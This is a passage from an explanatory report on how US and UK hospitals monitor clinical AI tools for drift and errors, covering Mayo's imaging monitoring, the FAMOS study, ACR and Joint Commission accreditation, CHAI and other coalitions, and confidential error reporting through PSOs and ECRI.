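| A tool that outlines arteries in the head and neck often failed | Very large or thinly sliced images, many from a new type of CT scanner | Stopped sending it those images and began a new model |
| Radiology staff approved far more body composition results than usual | A new user was approving results by mistake | Explained the system to the user and improved the training material |

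The artery tool shows why individual reports of failure may not be enough. When it failed, specialists had to outline the arteries from scratch, and the median time for the job rose from 19 to 44 minutes. They filed tickets, but each case looked different, and the team could not see what the cases had in common. Only the 2024 annual review, which compared many failures with successful runs, linked the failures to the new scanners and then to image size. The software had run for over an hour on some of these images before failing, longer than a specialist needed to do the work by hand.

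The four problems caught were real, and each had a known cause and a fix. In three, the tool produced no result, and in the fourth, a person used it incorrectly. None involved a tool that kept giving plausible answers while becoming less accurate, which is the more dangerous kind of drift. Mayo can detect this in three of its tools because specialists correct the outlines the AI draws and the team keeps the corrected versions. These corrections are better evidence than a radiology report because they record exactly what the AI got wrong.

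Concordance would probably have missed the nerve fiber and prostate failures, because a tool that doesn't run produces no output to compare. Counting how often the tool runs will reveal the problem within a week. Assess-AI might reveal it too, since ACR's *Assess AI Report User Guide* lists a report on the data each facility has submitted. But any hospital can count runs without a registry or a language model.

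Few hospitals could copy the rest of Mayo's approach. The Mayo team that monitors the tools also controls the routing software and works with the people who can rebuild the models. A hospital that buys its AI depends on the vendor to rebuild them.

### Monitoring without radiology reports

Hospitals can also look for drift without deciding whether the AI is right. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that does this at two large National Health Service trusts in the UK. "Federated" means that each trust analyzes its own data and shares only summary figures, whereas Assess-AI sends the text of reports to ACR. The test was a simulation using two commercial AI products and old chest X-rays, 898 at one trust and 564 at the other. Several of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, which makes the monitoring platform.

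FAMOS checks for three kinds of change. It checks the images for anything unusual, and at the first trust it flagged 78 of 898 X-rays. The researchers found that 90% of these had a quality problem, such as a badly positioned patient.

It also checks whether the AI is reporting a finding more or less often than before. For each X-ray, the software estimates how likely a positive result is for a patient of that age and sex. It compares this estimate with the AI's result and keeps a running total of the evidence that the odds of a positive result have doubled or halved. When the total crosses a limit, the software signals drift. The limits allow roughly a 5% chance of a false alarm for each finding and direction of change.

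Four signals appeared at the first trust. One product reported a type of lung opacity more often than expected and two abnormalities of the aorta less often, and the other reported masses in the middle of the chest more often. Neither vendor had updated its software. The patients may have changed in ways that age and sex do not capture, or the signals may have been chance, since the researchers ran many checks without adjusting for the number. Nobody examined whether the AI had become less accurate, so the signals are reasons to investigate rather than confirmed cases of drift.

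The third check was on the people using the AI. Four readers at each trust reviewed X-rays in ten sessions over three months and accepted or rejected the AI's findings. At the first trust, the acceptance rate stayed at about 72%. At the second, the fitted trend rose from about 70% to a little over 80%. The readers at the second trust were senior trainees who did the reviews on top of their normal duties, while those at the first were experienced radiographers with time set aside.

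The trainees may have become too trusting of the AI, or they may have learned when it was reliable. Luis and colleagues point out that their study cannot distinguish between these explanations because it had no independent record of the right answer. There were only four readers at the trust, and one agreed with the AI less over time. Still, rising agreement like this would make concordance misleading, because a registry that treats agreement as a sign of accuracy might record the change at the second trust as an improvement in the AI.

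The study also lost the raw monitoring data from the second trust, because the platform deleted it after 30 days and nobody extracted it in time. The researchers therefore could not report the image checks or the AI's results there. A hospital that lost its data this way could not work out afterwards when a fault began.

### From a badge to accreditation

Hospitals also need to decide who will look at the monitoring data and what would make them turn a tool off. ACR has tried to set norms for this through a recognition scheme it launched in June 2024, the ACR Recognized Center for Healthcare-AI (ARCH-AI). A practice that completes the process gets a badge, which ACR (2024) suggests displaying in waiting rooms to reassure patients and referring doctors.

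To qualify, a practice needs a group that oversees AI, a list of its AI tools, and security checks. It also has to test products on its own patients before using them and monitor them afterward. But recognition is based on the practice's own attestation that it does these things. Coombs and colleagues say that the criteria are "intentionally not prescriptive" so that practices can adapt them. That makes sense for a scheme that has to suit both university hospitals and small clinics, but it makes the badge little evidence of how well a practice does any of this.

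According to Radiology Business, 22 health systems with 965 facilities had joined ARCH-AI when only four systems were fully live in Assess-AI. At least 18 of the 22 were therefore not yet fully connected to the registry, although Coombs and colleagues list contributing to it among the criteria for ARCH-AI recognition. ACR may have added that criterion later, or it may accept a plan to join. The number of ARCH-AI participants is a poor guide to how many hospitals pool their data.

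In May 2026 ACR's governing council approved a more formal guideline for imaging AI, which the College calls a "practice parameter". ACR wrote it with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM). It covers much the same ground as ARCH-AI, and it advises practices to record the version of each tool and to define "stop rules", the conditions under which they will stop using it. The University of Michigan had to decide whether to stop using its sepsis tool when alerts surged at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Agreeing on a rule in advance spares staff an argument during a crisis, and practices can apply the rule without the vendor's cooperation.

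ACR's practice parameters usually open by stating that they are not inflexible rules and should not be used to establish a legal standard of care, the level of care a court expects of a reasonable practitioner. A court does not have to accept that, and a patient's lawyer could still cite the document as evidence of what careful departments do. Coombs and colleagues argue to administrators that records of testing and monitoring show that the hospital took reasonable care. Fear of lawsuits may therefore persuade some hospitals to follow the guideline even though ACR cannot make them.

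The next step is accreditation, in which ACR would evaluate a practice's arrangements instead of relying on the practice's own account. *American College of Radiology to establish AI accreditation program* (Becker's Hospital Review, March 2025) reported that ARCH-AI was a precursor to such a program and that ACR expected its council to approve the program in spring 2027. ACR announced the program on December 1, 2026, and will start with ten pilot sites in early 2027. *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports that the program will assess areas including local testing, staff training and continuous monitoring. It will also cover some AI that the FDA does not regulate as a medical device, so it could reach tools that no government agency has reviewed.

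The effect of AI accreditation will depend on which practices apply. The ACR already accredits CT and MRI facilities, and many of them need accreditation because Medicare will not pay outpatient providers for those scans without it. If AI accreditation remains voluntary, the practices that apply will probably be those that already monitor their tools well. Small practices that don't test their tools would benefit most from an outside evaluation, but they have little reason to seek one unless Medicare or private insurers require it.

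## Hospital coalitions share methods and set norms

ACR's registry covers only imaging. Hospitals also have to decide who may approve an AI scribe, what to ask the vendor of a risk score, and when to turn either off. Three American coalitions help with these decisions: the Health AI Partnership, the Trustworthy and Responsible AI Network (TRAIN) and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI). They have produced a lot of guidance, and the Joint Commission, the country's largest hospital accreditor, now offers a certification that draws on some of it. There is much less evidence that members warn one another about particular products.

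### Three networks with many of the same members

The Health AI Partnership started in April 2022 with ten healthcare organizations. According to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Empowering Healthcare with Responsible AI*, its founders came from Duke Health, the Mayo Clinic, the University of California at Berkeley and the law firm DLA Piper. They interviewed hospital leaders and held workshops on real cases. In May 2023 they published guides to eight decisions that come up during an AI tool's life, and they later published a method for judging whether a tool will widen health disparities.

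Microsoft and a group of large health systems, including Duke Health, Johns Hopkins and the Cleveland Clinic, announced the Trustworthy & Responsible AI Network (TRAIN) in March 2024. Members planned to share practices, list their AI tools on a secure portal, and build a national registry of results. They do not exchange patient data or algorithms.

CHAI began around 2021 as a working group of clinicians and researchers, many of them from academic centers such as Duke, Stanford and Mayo. It became a nonprofit in 2024, with the physician Brian Anderson as chief executive. CHAI (2025) counted nearly 3,000 member organizations in September 2025. CHAI's *Building Trust, Together* (2026) reported over 200 health systems, a small minority of the members, though one system can run dozens of hospitals. CHAI has fewer than ten staff, and about 1,000 people from its member organizations do most of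 the work.

| | Health AI Partnership | TRAIN | CHAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation | Microsoft, which supplies the technology | Founding partners, including hospitals, insurers and technology companies |
| What members share | Guides, case workshops | Practices, ways to measure results | Playbooks, descriptions of AI products, working groups, an online forum |
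| What a small hospital gets | Free guides, open monthly online sessions | Support through OCHIN and TruBridge, which serve community clinics and rural hospitals | Free playbooks, free use of a product registry |

Duke helped found all three. At least five of the 11 health systems that founded CHAI's registry were also early members of TRAIN. The best-connected hospitals therefore have several ways to hear from one another, and many small hospitals have none.

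### The laboratories that CHAI dropped

CHAI's most ambitious plan was to have independent "assurance laboratories" test AI products before hospitals bought them. In a late 2023 *JAMA* article, its leaders and officials from the FDA and ONC proposed a national network of these labs. Anderson called the test results "report cards" and promised to publish them in a national registry, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The nonprofit teaming up with Mayo on AI transparency*. CHAI's slides paired the network with the motto "All Models are Local", presumably because different labs could test a product on different kinds of patients.

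CHAI published draft rules for the labs in October 2024. It based them on ISO 17025, an international standard for testing laboratories, and expected to finish them by the end of April 2025 (Miliard's *CHAI*, Healthcare IT News). Anderson thought members might want stricter rules to stop developers from choosing whichever lab gave them the best result (Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI floats draft framework to certify AI assurance labs*).

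By early 2025 the plan had collapsed, according to DistilINFO, a health technology news site. Anderson said CHAI had assumed that doctors and nurses would care most about testing AI before purchase, but they were more worried about monitoring the AI they already had. Six months later CHAI announced that it would instead vet companies that sell tools for overseeing AI.

Anderson's explanation is plausible. The worst problems with Epic's sepsis model appeared after installation, and a lab could not have told each hospital how the model would perform on that hospital's patients. But a lab could have given buyers accuracy figures independent of the vendor. Small hospitals would have gained most, since they can't easily produce such figures themselves. A company that sells monitoring tools works for its customers and has no obvious reason to publish what it finds.

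Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* criticizes the coalition for changing its approach without explaining what happened to earlier projects. CHAI replies that it changes plans quickly to respond to its members.

### Model cards and the registry

CHAI kept its own version of the model card, which the vendor fills in. Fierce Healthcare reported that the draft met ONC's disclosure rule. The rule applies only to certified health record software, but the card can also cover other products. Once ONC's requirement ends, vendors can choose whether to supply a card unless a customer insists on one.

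CHAI previewed a public registry of these cards in June 2025 with the support of 36 health systems and AI companies, and opened a test version late that year. Developers can add products without joining CHAI, and uploading or reading a card is free, according to Healthcare Dive. A listed product gets what CHAI calls a "stamp of approval", but according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI creates central repository for AI model cards*, this only means the vendor has filled in the card correctly. A hospital still has to test the product on its own patients.

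CHAI's model cards seem useful but insufficient. In September 2025, University of Minnesota researchers met with ten leaders from six health systems in the state. Nong, Schulte and colleagues (2026), in *MN-AIR (Minnesota AI and Informatics Resource) Hub*, report that the leaders named the cards among the resources they valued, but said vendors often gave them too little information to judge a particular tool. The sample is small, but the cards are meant for buyers like these health systems.

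A card can also go out of date when the vendor updates the product. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) proposed that regulators require machine-readable cards with version numbers, so that hospitals and accreditors could check them continuously. CHAI could adopt the idea for its registry. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI embarks on post-deployment monitoring for AI as FDA oversight lags* (2025) reported that CHAI was considering how to add monitoring results from products in use. Such results would help buyers more than the vendor's description does. In February 2026, CHAI still described the registry as a place for model cards and a shared way for vendors and hospitals to submit information.

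### The Joint Commission's guidance

The Joint Commission is an independent nonprofit that evaluates more than 23,000 healthcare organizations and programs. In June 2025 it formed a partnership with CHAI, which Anderson said would help hospitals use AI "at a scale we have never been able to achieve before" (Joint Commission (2025)). Their guidance followed on September 17. Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* has seven elements:

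- **Policies and governance.** Someone with technical expertise leads the hospital's use of AI, and the board gets regular reports on the results.
- **Privacy and transparency.** Staff tell patients, when appropriate, that AI directly affects their care.
- **Data security.** Contracts limit what a vendor may do with patient data and forbid it to re-identify patients.
- **Quality monitoring.** The hospital asks how the vendor tested the tool, then keeps checking it locally, most often where it informs clinical decisions.
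- **Voluntary, blinded reporting.** The hospital reports AI safety events to an independent organization, which can warn others without naming the hospital.
- **Risk and bias assessment.** The hospital finds out whether anyone has tested the tool on patients like its own.
- **Education and training.** Users learn what the tool is for and where it is unreliable.

This is a reasonable list, and a hospital that followed it closely would have had a good chance of discovering the weaknesses of Epic's original sepsis model. But the guidance sets no minimum accuracy and no sample size for tests. The Joint Commission and CHAI state that they are not trying to validate the tools themselves. They also accept monitoring supplied by a vendor, for example through a dashboard built into the health record. That is realistic for a hospital with no data scientists, but it means the vendor measures the performance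 of its own product.

### From advice to certification

On May 27, 2026, CHAI published playbooks that turn the guidance into specific procedures and templates. More than 150 people from over 100 healthcare organizations worked on them, according to *Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) Launches In-Depth Governance Playbooks* (Pennic, 2026). The playbooks cover eight subjects, including budgeting for AI oversight, managing vendors, and reviewing each tool from selection to retirement.

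A few days later, the Joint Commission launched a certification based on the playbooks. Any healthcare organization can apply, even one the Joint Commission does not accredit, and the certificate covers the organization's procedures rather than individual products (Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*). The fee depends on the organization's type and size.

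Hackensack Meridian Health, which runs 18 hospitals in New Jersey, was the first to earn the Joint Commission's AI certification. Its chief digital officer, Joel Klein, describes the review in Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026). The assessor used "tracers", as the Joint Commission does in ordinary hospital surveys. The assessor picked an AI tool from the hospital's inventory and asked for everything connected with it, including the vendor's contract, the data staff had used to evaluate the tool, and their risk assessment. The assessor then asked users whether they knew the tool existed and whether they relied on it or ignored it. An emergency nurse replied that staff treat its output as one more piece of data, like a white blood cell count.

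That is a tougher check than ACR's ARCH-AI badge, for which a practice attests to its own procedures. A tracer might reveal that nurses have never heard of their hospital's impressive written policy. But the assessor does not measure the tool's accuracy, so a hospital could presumably pass with a mediocre sepsis model if it had tested the model, understood its limits and recorded its reasons for keeping it.

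Hospitals may come to treat the certification as more than optional because the Joint Commission also accredits hospitals. Medicare generally accepts that accreditation as evidence that a hospital meets the program's safety conditions, so accredited hospitals take the Joint Commission's standards seriously. The AI certification is separate, and a hospital without it keeps its accreditation and its Medicare payments. But if the Joint Commission moved even one requirement, such as an inventory of AI tools, into its accreditation standards, thousands of hospitals would have to comply.

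Litigation may give the certification some force before then. Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care* suggests that certified hospitals could cite their certification in court as evidence of responsible practice, and that hospitals without a comparable framework may face more scrutiny as norms become established. Competition could also matter. Hackensack Meridian has advertised being the first to earn the certification, and Anderson told Healthcare Dive that many CHAI members were preparing to follow (*Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission's responsible health AI certification*, 2026).

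### Few warnings about named products

Most of what the three coalitions have published is about methods, which are easy to share. Joyce and colleagues describe a typical one from Bryan Health, a health system in Nebraska. A workgroup there decides whether a proposed AI tool needs a full review. If it does, specialists in clinical care, information technology, law, quality and data analysis each answer their own set of 12 questions, and the workgroup combines the answers into a single risk profile. Another hospital could quickly copy all 60 questions. Bryan is still working out how to monitor tools after installation, and monitoring is harder to copy because it depends on local data and staff.

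Warnings about a particular product are more sensitive. A hospital that shares one admits it used a faulty tool on patients and may upset a vendor whose software it relies on daily. Joyce and colleagues want policymakers to consider legal protection for hospitals that share information about AI risks, which suggests fear of liability stops some hospitals from sharing it.

TRAIN's planned registry of results could reveal which products perform badly. But in March 2026 Joyce and colleagues cited ACR's registry as an early example of the kind, so TRAIN's had probably not made much progress. CHAI's model cards list known risks, but only those the vendor discloses.

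The fifth element of the Joint Commission's guidance recommends that hospitals report faults through existing channels, such as patient safety organizations. Yet reporting to outsiders is not one of the playbooks' eight subjects or the certification's five areas. The Joint Commission may include it under monitoring, but it no longer has its own heading. Reporting a fault mostly helps other hospitals, so a voluntary scheme needs to emphasize it more than any other element.

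Members may well warn one another about faulty products in private. More than 300 people joined CHAI's online forum in its first four months, some working groups meet every week, and Epic's customers have their own user groups. Outsiders cannot tell how often such warnings are given, and hospitals that don't take part won't hear any of them.

### Objections to CHAI

Some of CHAI's critics object to the role of technology companies. Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates* names Microsoft, Amazon and Google among the founding partners. It also reports that researchers from companies such as Amazon, Intel, Oracle and Microsoft lead CHAI's roughly 15 groups on specific uses of AI. Vendors therefore help write the norms that hospitals will apply to them.

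CHAI answers that anyone can join and that it works by consensus. Useful guidance would also be hard to write without the people who build the models, and hospitals can raise complaints with vendors there. But a group that needs both buyers and sellers to agree will find it easier to require paperwork than to set minimum performance standards. So far CHAI has produced a card for vendors to fill in but has not required a minimum level of accuracy. Hospital staff may also hesitate to criticize a product in a forum that its vendor can read. The companies CHAI vets also stand to gain from its playbooks, since they can sell hospitals tools for following them.

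Another complaint is that large academic centers dominate. The health systems that founded the registry include Stanford, Kaiser Permanente, Mount Sinai and the Cleveland Clinic, which have far more data scientists than a rural hospital. To address this, CHAI worked with the National Association of Community Health Centers, and in July 2026 it presented a guide on overseeing AI to a network of New York health centers (CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026)). Chandra Beasley, the information technology director of South Carolina's association of community health centers, praised the playbooks for taking account of clinics' limited capacity and their habit of sharing services. Her praise is encouraging, but she was quoted at the launch, before clinics had had time to use the playbooks.

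The Trump administration's health officials raised a different objection in 2025, when they accused CHAI of acting as a private regulator whose rules would favor large companies over start-ups. Anderson describes CHAI as a public-private partnership in which companies inform officials so that they can make better policy. CHAI has no legal power to keep a product off the market, and a start-up can list its product in the registry for free. The objection will be stronger if certification becomes common and hospitals demand extensive documents from every vendor, because a company with five employees will find it harder to produce them than Microsoft will. But the administration has also removed the federal disclosure rule, so hospitals that want standard information about a product now depend more on private groups like CHAI.

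### Which hospitals test AI on their own patients

Paige Nong, who led the Minnesota discussion, also led a national study of local testing, *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025). In the 2023 American Hospital Association survey it used, 65% of hospitals reported using predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on data from their own hospital or health system, and 44% had checked for bias. These figures imply that about a quarter of all hospitals were using predictive models without having checked their accuracy locally.

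Hospitals were more likely to test models if they built their own, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger health system. This fits the published tests of Epic's sepsis model, which came mostly from big institutions. But the survey relied on hospitals' own answers, and a "check" could be anything from a quick look at some alerts to a full study.

ONC's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025) used the 2024 survey and found that 71% of hospitals had predictive AI. About four in five of these said they evaluated it for accuracy. The two analyses may not have counted evaluations in the same way, so the large apparent improvement is uncertain. Use of predictive AI was still uneven, at 86% of hospitals in larger systems and 37% of independent ones.

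Stanford researchers analyzed data from more than 3,500 hospitals and found that AI use clusters in certain regions, while areas with the greatest healthcare needs are less likely to benefit (Health AI Partnership's *The Landscape of AI Implementation in US Hospitals*). Hospitals without predictive AI avoid its errors, so some of the hospitals least able to test it are less exposed for now. That protection will shrink as vendors build more AI into software that small hospitals already own.

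A small hospital can learn what to test from a free playbook, but somebody still has to extract the data, decide which patients really had the condition and do the statistics. In a larger system, one central team can do this for many hospitals. Independent hospitals could get similar help by sharing a data analyst, much as community health centers already share other services. A shared analyst would probably help them more than another set of guidelines. Joyce and colleagues want policymakers to make sure hospitals with fewer resources get technical support.

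### Does joining change what hospitals do?

CHAI's published figures measure activity. CHAI (2026) reports that in 2025 more than 1,000 people took part in its working groups and more than 650 members attended its events. It also reports just over 220 downloads of working-group publications "in 2026", which is low for a coalition of nearly 3,000 organizations, even if the count covers only the ten weeks before the announcement. The count predates the playbooks, which may have attracted more readers.

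A senior official at the University of Texas System says in the same announcement that joining CHAI helped the university system establish common frameworks across its campuses. This is some evidence that joining affected policy, but it does not show whether the university system now tests more of its tools or catches more errors. The Health AI Partnership planned to survey and interview its members about how well they could apply its guides, which could provide better evidence.

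Hackensack Meridian's certification is weak evidence that the new norms change behavior. The review took three weeks, but the health system had already been using its own AI oversight framework for four years. Certification may have recognized existing good practice, and most of the earliest applicants will probably be hospitals that also had their own oversight in place.

New policies may also fail to reach the people who use the tools. Healthcare Dive cites an American Medical Association survey in which more than 80% of physicians said they use AI professionally, and a Wolters Kluwer report in which only 27% of clinicians said they knew how their organization was addressing AI governance.

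To measure the effect of membership, researchers would need to see whether local testing increased more at hospitals that joined than at similar hospitals that did not. The American Hospital Association already surveys hospitals about testing, so researchers could match several years of its data with the coalitions' membership lists.

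## Confidential reporting of AI errors

Confidential reporting is supposed to let a hospital warn others about a faulty AI tool without annoying the vendor or handing evidence to a patient's lawyer. The hospital describes the problem to an outside organization, which warns other hospitals without naming the one that reported it. American hospitals have reported drug mix-ups and faulty pumps this way for decades, and in August 2026 the nonprofit ECRI opened its reporting network explicitly to AI errors. ECRI has begun to receive reports, though most AI errors probably go unreported. It does not appear to have published a count of these reports or a warning based on any of them.

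### Inside the hospital

Suppose an AI summary of a patient's record lists a blood thinner that the patient stopped taking last year. The doctor knows the patient, so she ignores the line and prescribes correctly. This is a *near miss*, an error that someone catches before it harms a patient. Near misses often outnumber harmful events, as Joyce and colleagues point out, and they let a hospital fix a weakness before anyone gets hurt. But the doctor may well not report the error, because dismissing it took ten seconds and reporting it would take several minutes.

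If a doctor catches an outdated medication list produced by an AI tool and reports it, she fills in a form in the hospital's incident system, where staff also record falls and medication errors. The patient safety officer who reads the form sees an outdated list that a doctor caught in time. If the form has no question about AI, the officer has little reason to send it to anyone who could examine the software.

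Duke Health, a university health system in North Carolina, has added an AI flag to its safety reporting form, and Joyce and colleagues describe how flagged reports are handled. A clinical owner and a model owner are accountable for each AI tool at Duke. When a report is flagged, both owners join the ordinary safety review, along with a clinician who reviews AI events and a monitor from the AI governance team. The reviewing clinician records the event's root cause, its severity, and the harm it could have caused, even if it caused none. The owners then carry out the fix, and severe cases go to Duke's AI leadership.

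In the invented case, the reviewers might discover that the summary tool began reading an old medication list after a vendor's update. They could then look for other patients with the same error. Duke keeps a separate list of complaints that are not safety events, such as a tool fitting badly into the working day. Its dashboards show normalized counts of events by tool, place and severity, presumably so that a tool doesn't look dangerous just because many people use it.

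This arrangement adds almost no work for the person reporting and brings in people who can trace the fault. But someone still has to set the flag, and the doctor may not realize that software wrote the summary. Some health systems deal with this by having an AI specialist review any report that might involve AI. Joyce and colleagues don't report how many events were flagged, so it is unknown how well Duke's flag works. Their account is also an insider's, since one of them, Nicoleta Economou, directs Duke's AI oversight program, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*.

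Medicare gives clinicians a small incentive to adopt this kind of reporting. It adjusts their payments using a quality score, and MDinteractive's *2026 MIPS IA_PSPA_34* describes how they can earn credit toward that score by adding a field for AI-related events to a safety reporting system. The field must cover near misses, and the practice needs a process for finding the cause of each event. Events involving any electronic tool that supports clinical decisions count, so staff don't have to decide whether a risk score is really AI. But clinicians can choose from many such activities, and this one rewards them for having the field even if few people use it.

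### Patient safety organizations

One way to report an error outside the hospital is through a federally listed patient safety organization (PSO). Congress created the PSO system in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. *Meeting on the Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Safety Program* (2024), a notice from the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), explains that PSOs analyze the reports, after which de-identified data can go into a national network of databases. AHRQ publishes standard forms called Common Formats to make reports comparable.

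The Act makes this material confidential and privileged. Privilege means a patient who sues generally cannot obtain the material or use it in court. The privilege covers discussions and analyses as well as the reports, according to a guide from the University of California (2026). This matters for AI because an honest analysis might conclude that nurses relied on a score nobody had tested locally, and few hospitals would write that down if a plaintiff could read it.

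The protection does not cover the patient's medical record, so a patient can still prove what the doctors did. Courts have disagreed about whether it covers reports that a hospital must keep anyway. In 2017 the Florida Supreme Court held that the Act did not shield incident reports that state law required.

Some patient safety organizations (PSOs) have started to discuss AI with their members. The Washington State Hospital Association describes one that helps hospitals learn from each other's incidents and near misses, and lists inaccurate notes from AI scribes among the new risks. A hospital in that group could hear about another's problem without learning which hospital had it. The national databases are less developed. The Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services found that the PSO program had not fully used newer technologies, including AI, to overcome the barriers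 that hold those databases back. It recommended clarifying the cybersecurity protections and the limits on how others may use the data, presumably because doubts about these discourage PSOs from contributing.

### ECRI's Problem Reporting Network

The patient safety organization that ECRI runs with the Institute for Safe Medication Practices has gathered more than 8 million safety reports. ECRI's separate Problem Reporting Network has taken reports about medical devices and other technology since 1972. On August 25, 2026, ECRI (2026) announced that the network would also take reports of errors, malfunctions and near misses involving AI.

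ECRI's reporting service is free and confidential. A clinician can report any incident in which an AI tool may have contributed to an error, without having to prove that it did. ECRI's clinicians and engineers investigate the report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a risk, they send manufacturers, care providers and regulators a hazard report that describes the problem and recommends what to do.

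Reporting to ECRI is probably the best way for the doctor with the faulty summary to warn other hospitals. The FDA takes reports about medical devices, and a program that summarizes records may not be one, but ECRI accepts reports about any AI tool used in patient care. ECRI also usually replies, which may encourage people to keep reporting.

ECRI has no power to make a vendor explain why its model went wrong, so some investigations may end with a description of the fault but not its cause. The network is also separate from ECRI's patient safety organization (PSO), so a report sent only to the network is presumably covered by ECRI's promise of confidentiality but not by the legal privilege for PSO reports. A cautious hospital lawyer might therefore prefer the PSO.

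On November 18, 2026, ECRI's president, Marcus Schabacker, told a conference that the network had begun to receive AI reports. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), he also announced an FDA contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in real use, and said ECRI was looking for hospitals to take part. He gave no timetable or contract value. The network had been open to AI reports for only 12 weeks by then, and investigations take time, so the lack of published warnings proves little. But nobody outside ECRI can yet tell whether the network has caught a fault that hospitals had missed.

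Schabacker also advised hospitals to settle who can override a device immediately, and who decides whether to suspend it across a unit and when it is safe to use again. Otherwise, a hospital could receive a good warning and leave the tool running while its managers worked out who should make the decision.

### A survey without an error rate

ECRI's survey of 124 people, mostly safety and quality leaders, also asked whether they had met an AI output in the past year that they believed was incorrect or misleading. The numbers of people below are approximate, worked out from the percentages:

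| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Had met a wrong or misleading output | 31% | 38 |
| Had not | 34% | 42 |
| Unsure | 35% | 44 |
| Reported that an AI error reached a patient or affected a care decision | 9% | 11 |

The survey counted people, so its figures of 31% and 9% are not the rates at which AI makes errors or harms patients. Calculating an error rate requires both the number of errors and the number of outputs. Suppose one hospital's AI writes 100,000 summaries and the safety director hears of one mistake, while another hospital's AI writes 1,000 summaries and 200 are wrong. Both directors would answer yes, and the survey would count each of them once.

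Nobody checked the respondents' beliefs against patients' records, either. Most respondents manage safety and may rarely use the tools, so they know mainly about errors that others report to them. A director who answers no may work at a hospital with accurate AI, or at one with little or no error reporting. People who have had trouble with AI may also be more likely to answer a survey about it.

The most useful finding is probably that 35% of safety leaders, the people a hospital would expect to know, were unsure whether they had seen an AI error in the previous year.

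### How much harm hospitals miss

Hospitals overlook a lot of harm even when no AI is involved. The best evidence comes from the Inspector General's office, because its reviewers looked for harm themselves before asking hospitals about it. They examined the care of 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018 and found 299 harm events. In 2023 they asked the hospitals whether their systems had recorded these. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that 154 hospitals replied, covering 266 events:

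| | Harm events |
|---|---|
| Missing from the hospital's systems | About 130 (49%) |
| Unclear | About 42 (16%) |
| Recorded | 94 (35%) |

In 46% of the missed cases, staff did not consider the event to be harm, and in another 18% the hospital did not normally record that kind of event. Hospitals were no more likely to record severe events than temporary ones, so even serious AI errors may go unrecorded.

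Few of the recorded events led to improvements or outside reports. The reviewers could tell for 48 of them whether the hospital had investigated. Hospitals had investigated 17, and 11 of those investigations led to an improvement such as staff training or closer monitoring. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* adds that Medicare or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 events to outside authorities, and hospitals reported five of those. They voluntarily reported seven of the other 79 so that others could learn from them. In all, hospitals reported 12 of the 266 events to outsiders, or fewer than one in 20.

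This is an improvement on 2012, when HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* estimated that incident reporting systems captured only 14% of harm events. Part of the improvement may come from the newer study's broader definition, which also counted other surveillance systems. Hospitals most often found the 94 recorded events by reviewing medical records or monitoring patients in real time. Looking for harm systematically seems to work better than waiting for someone to report it.

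In *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the HHS Inspector General recommended that federal agencies agree on common definitions of harm. The report's web page still lists that recommendation as unimplemented. Hospitals are unlikely to agree on what counts as harm from AI until they agree on what counts as harm in general.

### Why AI errors are harder to report

Staff may not know that AI was involved in an error, because a risk score or a summary can look like any other part of the health record. A list of the hospital's AI tools helps, as does a note in the patient's record that AI was used. Healthcare Innovation's *AI for Diagnostics Tops ECRI's Patient Safety Challenge List* (2026) reports that ECRI has recommended that staff document when they used AI in a diagnosis and how it affected their thinking. The note would let a reviewer trace an error months later, but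 it also adds to busy clinicians' paperwork.

Even staff who know that a tool is AI may not recognize a fault, because every predictive tool is sometimes wrong. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe a device that estimates a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the device has not necessarily malfunctioned, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives the same estimate for each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it has a fault that a report about a single patient could not reveal.

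Pooling reports helps only if people file enough of them. Suppose a tool is normally wrong 5% of the time and an update raises that to 10%. A doctor who sees 20 results a month would encounter two errors a month on average instead of one. She is unlikely to notice the change, because even before the update she would have seen two or more errors in about one month in four.

Fifty such doctors see 1,000 results a month, and their errors rise from about 50 to about 100, an increase that is very unlikely to be due to chance. But if they report only one error in ten, the hospital goes from about five reports a month to about ten. Even if the tool hadn't changed, the hospital would get ten or more reports by chance in about one month in 30. A training session that reminded staff to use the form could also double the number of reports. Incident reports are therefore a poor way to measure drift,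 although a single detailed report can still expose a fault with an obvious cause, such as an outdated medication list.

Other problems never look like incidents. Babic and colleagues imagine a triage tool so unhelpful that doctors ignore it. Nobody gets hurt and nobody files a report, so the hospital keeps paying for the tool and other hospitals may buy it.

### AI in the FDA's device reports

MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device problems, gives some idea of what reports about AI look like. Hospitals and manufacturers must both report deaths and serious injuries linked to a device, but hospitals can choose whether to report malfunctions that hurt nobody.

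Reports to a federal agency about devices that use AI often contain too little information to determine whether the AI contributed to the problem. In 2024, Handley and colleagues reviewed 429 such reports. They judged that AI may have played a part in 108 (25%), and they could not tell in another 148 (34%) because the reports lacked enough information.

Babic and colleagues studied a larger set of 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, and found that reports on AI devices were less complete than reports on devices in general:

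| Missing information | AI devices | Devices overall |
|---|---|---|
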